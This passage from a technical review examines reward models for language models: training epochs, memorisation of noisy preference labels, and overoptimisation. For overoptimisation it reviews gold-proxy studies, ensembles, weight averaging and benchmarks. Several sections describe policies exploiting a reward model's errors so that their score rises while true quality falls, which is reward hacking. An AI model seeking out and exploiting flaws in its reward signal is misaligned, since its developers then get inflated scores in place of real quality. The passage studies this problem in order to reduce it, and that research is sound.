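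This pattern looks like ordinary overfitting, with one best amount of training. No second descent appears, though one might with much longer training. The product is only a rough guide, because a high learning rate can also cause other problems, such as unstable training.

A second epoch helped less in other runs. The score rose from 65.6 to 66.7 with the Skywork mixture of 80,000 curated pairs, and from 63.4 to 63.7 with a Qwen model as the starting point. Two reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so gains of about a point could be chance. Still, eight of the eighteen best models in the study's comparison of starting models and datasets had trained for two epochs.

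Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on human labels performed best after one epoch. The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people who rated responses from 21 language models. The second, Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs from users who each picked the best of four responses from a single model. Validation accuracy after one epoch was 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three epochs it was 63% and 69%, and it was substantially worse after longer runs.

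The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, since Malik and colleagues could turn a gain from the second epoch into a loss by changing only the learning rate. It may also explain the collapse in performance that *Command A* reports on a second pass. How much a model learns in one epoch depends on the learning rate, so advice about the number of epochs means little unless it specifies the rate.

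The labels also differed, since GPT-4o had labelled the 270,000 Tulu pairs. A single AI judge is likely to be more consistent than hundreds of people with different tastes, even if it has its own biases. When labels are consistent, more of what a model learns on a second pass should hold for new pairs.

Repetition within an epoch may also matter. When a Community Alignment user picks one of four responses, the choice yields three pairs with the same preferred response, so a single epoch trains the model on that response three times. In PRISM, a prompt with four ranked responses gives six pairs, and each response appears in three of them.

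The tests also differed. Malik and colleagues tested mostly on responses whose correctness they had checked, while Verhoeven and colleagues tested on people's own choices, which are noisier. If a quarter of those choices went against the majority, the measured drops of 2 and 3 points would correspond to true drops of 4 and 6 points. No study has varied the labels, the learning rate and the test separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

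Many developers save several checkpoints during training and choose among them. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained reward models on smaller datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs for at least two epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. This is a form of early stopping, and it makes an interpolation peak less likely to appear in published results.

### What reward models memorise

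A reward model can rank a training pair correctly because it has memorised the label or because it has learned a general rule. Verhoeven and colleagues separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = average probability of the recorded preference when the pair is in the training data − average probability when it is not

If a model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.95 when trained with the pair and 0.40 when trained without it, the score is 0.55. If the probability is 0.95 either way, the score is zero, because the other training data were enough to predict the label.

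To estimate both averages, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different parts of each dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. All of a user's pairs were held out together, so that a model could not infer a held-out choice from the same person's other choices. Training changed 22.5 million added parameters in each model, more than 150 per pair. The researchers trained for three epochs, past the point of best validation accuracy, to make memorisation easier to see.

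The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, so the models retained some information about their training pairs after one pass. By the end of the third epoch, they gave most recorded preferences a high probability. High memorisation scores were still rare, because the models could predict many of those preferences without training on them.

Some pairs stayed in the middle of the range even when they were in the training data. In PRISM, these included answers to politically charged questions, where people with different views would choose different answers. A model that had interpolated its labels would have ranked these pairs correctly too, usually with high confidence. The models therefore seem not to have reached interpolation after three epochs, and only the few runs that continued for ten epochs appear to have reached it.

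The strength of a user's preference was one of the best predictors of memorisation. When users strongly preferred a response, the models became much more confident in that label after training on it, but hardly any better at predicting it when it was held out. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a good reward model should apply general rules to clear cases and save memorisation for difficult ones. In PRISM, the pattern arose partly because the training loss took preference strength into account. But it also appeared in Community Alignment, where users had not rated the strength of their preferences and the researchers estimated it from other people's choices.

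The models also memorised exceptions to simple rules. They tended to give high scores to answers that were long, complied with a request or resembled the writing style of popular language models. When a user had preferred a very short answer or a refusal, the models often ranked the pair correctly only if they had trained on it. In the Community Alignment dataset, they memorised more of the choices of users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result.

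These exceptions may be correct labels, since a one-word answer is sometimes the best one and a refusal is sometimes right. A high memorisation score means the model could not predict a label from the rest of the data, which may be because the label is a mistake or because the model has not learned the reason for it. In both cases, the label acts as noise for that model.

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs. The larger model memorised slightly more, and its predictions for held-out pairs improved little. Two model sizes are too few to show a double-descent peak, but the result suggests that a larger reward model may use its extra capacity mostly to memorise its training labels.

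With far more data, a reward model can learn rules that explain some of the exceptions. Early in training, the *WorldPM* models ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Each training pair was new to the models, so they must have been learning when a shorter answer is better. The number of labels a reward model has to memorise individually therefore depends on both the amount of data and the annotators' error rate, as does the model size at which an interpolation peak could appear.

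## Experiments that optimise outputs against the reward model

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well a reward model ranks typical responses, but developers use its scores to search for unusual ones. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning trains the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates, so one large error can do more harm than many small ones.

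### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy can give 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, and their true quality rises in even steps from 0 to 1. Reward model A reverses the order within each successive group of three among the best 999 responses, and makes no other errors. Reward model B ranks everything correctly except the worst response, to which it gives a huge score. Each model gets 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 99.8%. The table shows the average true quality of the responses each model picks.

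| Responses sampled | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Model B's choices improve at first because small samples rarely contain the worst response. A sample of 1,000 contains it 63% of the time, and model B then always picks it. As in the three-armed example, an ordinary test set would barely reveal this problem, because only about four of 2,000 random pairs would include that response.

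In reinforcement learning, the size of the error matters too. Suppose model B's other scores run from 0 to 1, and the policy follows the earlier e^(λ × score) formula with λ = 1. Model B's accuracy is the same whether it gives the worst response a score of 1.1 or 20, but the policy produces that response 0.2% of the time in the first case and more than 99.99% of the time in the second.

A peak at the interpolation threshold does not necessarily produce errors like this. In ridgeless regression with normally distributed features, the expected true reward of the best of n responses is the correlation between scores and true rewards, multiplied by a number that grows with n. With the signal and noise used earlier (r² = 1 and s² = 0.25), picking the best of 1,000 raises the true reward by 2.9 standard deviations at g = 0.5, 1.6 at g = 1.1 and 1.9 at g = 2. The gain is smallest near the threshold,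 but it still grows with more selection. The true reward falls only if the errors are more extreme than those of a normal distribution, or if the search reaches responses unlike those in the training data.

A reward model near the interpolation threshold should be especially vulnerable to unfamiliar responses, because a policy could move far along a direction in which the training data hardly vary and so raise its score a lot without improving its responses.

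### The rise and fall of gold reward

Overoptimisation is a rise in the reward model's score while true quality falls. Measuring it with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold reward model labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models from the GPT-3 family, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

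The gold reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of responses have moved from the original policy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward closely followed these curves, where a and b are fitted constants:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

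reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). Halving b doubles both the highest gold reward and the distance at which it occurs. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward declined. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

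For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten responses, which had a gold score of 0.48. It picked a description of a tornado from 100 responses. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though. The response the proxy picked from 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

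Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answer. They also proved that independent, normally distributed errors would reduce the gain but never reverse it, as in the ridgeless example.

They trained proxies of every size on different amounts of data and compared the validation losses. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, no size did much better than chance. Beyond that, every size improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster. They report no peak in validation loss.

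Training these proxies could hardly have revealed double descent. Their labels contained no random noise, although judgements too subtle for a small proxy to learn could have acted as noise. The proxies were also far from fitting their labels. With 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A model that had memorised its labels would probably have made confident mistakes on new pairs, raising its loss well above 0.693. One epoch on 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655, so the proxies needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps.

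### How far more comparisons can help

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. A dataset with M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and gives no information about the rest. On average, the best of 2M responses lies at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This limit grows slowly, from 3.8 with 600 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000.

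The policy's KL divergence, K, sets a second limit of √(2K) standard deviations. Optimising much beyond K = log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

The same square-root-of-log growth holds for labels with Bradley–Terry noise, though the guaranteed constant is smaller. To prove that a policy can achieve this growth, the researchers use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected reward given all the comparisons, averaging over every set of rewards that could have produced the labels. The theorem does not guarantee the same result for a reward model that uses a single interpolating fit.

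A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained for one pass with a small weight decay. The researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. Without label noise, the square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this maximum.

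They repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies, but reported no noisy runs for the 4-billion-parameter one. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels and affected close pairs more often than clear ones, so it was more realistic than uniform flips. The curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation, although plain log M fitted the smallest proxy equally well.

These results make a large dip in gold reward unlikely at the amounts of data they cover. But Aouad and colleagues trained on each label only once, so the proxies could not fit the same wrong labels repeatedly. They also used only ten amounts of data per setting, each about twice the previous one, so they could have missed a narrow dip between two of them.

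Reporting only the result at the best n also hides some of the damage at other values of n. Model B in the earlier example scores 0.94 by this measure, even though its choices at n = 1,000 are very poor. The researchers could find the best n because they had the gold scores, which a developer does not have.

### Ensembles under label noise

If reward models make different large errors, combining them should make those errors harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), using the same kind of gold-model experiment but with 25% of the training labels wrong. They trained five reward models for five epochs on the same labels. The models differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

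The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score one response 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 5.9, and all give another response 1.5. The mean favours the first response, 2.0 to 1.5. The lowest score favours the second, 1.5 to 0.8, and so does the mean minus half the variance, 1.5 to 0.1. The last two rules are conservative because a high score from a single model cannot make a bad response win.

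When reward models of 44 million parameters chose the best of 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold reward over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. There was no overoptimisation with the conservative rules for combining the ensemble's scores, but there was with the mean when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation with the conservative rules took only a small penalty for leaving the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which substantially reduced the final gold reward.

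Optimisation shifted the policies towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores started much higher than with clean ones. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean score, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance.

Coste and colleagues also come closest to the missing comparison of sizes, by training reward models of three sizes on equally noisy data. The larger models generally led to better results. The table shows how often the policy that used the variance penalty beat policies based on single reward models.

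| Reward model size | Best of 12,500 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

If one of these sizes were at an interpolation peak, the ensemble should help it most. The ensemble does help the largest model most in best-of-n sampling, but not in reinforcement learning. The two larger models also differ in size by a factor of thirty, and the researchers do not report whether any model fitted its training labels.

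### Averaging the weights

Running an ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the models' weights into a single reward model. This works only if all the models start from the same pretrained network and their weights stay close enough together for the averaged model to perform well.

Researchers trained reward models on summary comparisons labelled by a large language model. With clean labels, a policy trained with the average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the same language model. When the researchers swapped 25% of the labels, the averaged models again gave better policies than single reward models or a two-member ensemble.

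A simplified theory explains why averaging weights can work better than averaging scores. Suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability p. When many runs' scores are averaged, the feature's influence is proportional to p. When their weights are averaged, it is proportional to p², because averaging weakens the feature in both the network's internal layer and its output layer. A general pattern with p = 0.9 therefore outweighs a quirk with p = 0.1 by 81 to 1 when weights are averaged, compared with 9 to 1 when scores are averaged. Models use the quirks of single runs to memorise wrong labels, so averaging the weights should reduce memorisation.

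Ramé and colleagues also measured accuracy on the swapped labels. In their main example, two reward models matched about 90% of the unswapped training labels but only 45% to 49% of the swapped ones. The models' accuracy on validation pairs was about 77%, so a model that had memorised nothing would have matched about 23% of the swapped labels. The two models had therefore memorised perhaps a third of the swapped labels, which is a large share but far short of interpolation.

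### Why the success of averaging does not prove a peak

Averaging scores or weights mainly reduces variance, which peaks at the interpolation threshold but also exists far from it. In the first least-squares table, label noise causes all of the error at g = 0.5, where the model cannot fit its labels at all. The reward models of Ramé and colleagues benefited from averaging even though they had not interpolated. A better test for a peak would be to train ensembles at many sizes and check whether their advantage is greatest at an intermediate size.

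A peak could also exist even if averaging runs had no effect. In ridgeless regression with fixed features, every run on the same data ends at the same weights, so averaging five runs changes nothing. Averaging could remove the error from label noise only if the runs had different labels. Neural networks do vary between runs, but those trained on the same wrong labels still share some of the resulting error.

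*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) separates these two parts for linear models trained repeatedly on the same noisy labels. The error that label noise causes in a single model grows roughly with the square root of training time. Averaging does not remove the part that all models share, but under certain conditions that part stays bounded. Ensembles should therefore help more as training gets longer.

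Reward models can share other errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that ensembles are more robust under optimisation if their members were pretrained separately than if they differ only in the final stage of training. Even then, policies can exploit flaws that every member has. If all the reward models have learned to favour long answers, they will all give a bad long answer a similarly high score, so a penalty for disagreement will not help.

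### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

If held-out accuracy reliably predicted the quality of the final policy, developers could look for a peak without training any policies, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Among five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were, although the differences in loss were small.

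Accuracy should matter a lot in best-of-n sampling, because a reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by using each to choose the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Accuracy on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the spread of scores across the policy's own responses. If the spread is small, the policy gets almost the same reward whatever it does, so it learns slowly. The paper proves that, as variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles this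 lower limit on training time.

To test the idea, they squeezed the gold scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy, but the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. After one epoch of policy training, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the squeezed one.

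A wide spread of reward scores helps only if the reward model ranks outputs well. One public reward model had the highest score variance for every policy that Razin and colleagues tested, and the policies raised its score the most. Their gold reward did not rise accordingly, because the reward model was inaccurate. A reward model that has fitted many wrong labels might behave the same way, since fitting them widens the gaps between its scores.

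Three smaller studies from 2026 also compared accuracy with results after optimisation. *PRMB* covers counselling conversations, *Personalized RewardBench* covers the preferences of individual users, and *R-Align* covers reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. The table gives correlations between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chosen responses or trained policies.

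| Study | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | not reported as one figure |
| *PRMB* | 0.63 to 0.70 | not tested |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The ranges cover different benchmarks. Some of the low figures probably reflect small samples or similar reward models. On one benchmark in *R-Align*, for example, every accuracy lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with policy quality. A stricter score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on the same benchmark.

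Malik and colleagues also trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Reward models built from a different version of the language model than the policy often did badly, even with top benchmark scores. Several of the reward models that worked well were trained for more than one epoch, so some repetition of the labels was not harmful in itself.

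In such a setup, even a sizeable dip in accuracy near the interpolation threshold might hardly affect the policy. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by its performance on the final tasks. A developer who trains for longer, or who can't measure true quality during training, could still end up with an overoptimised policy.
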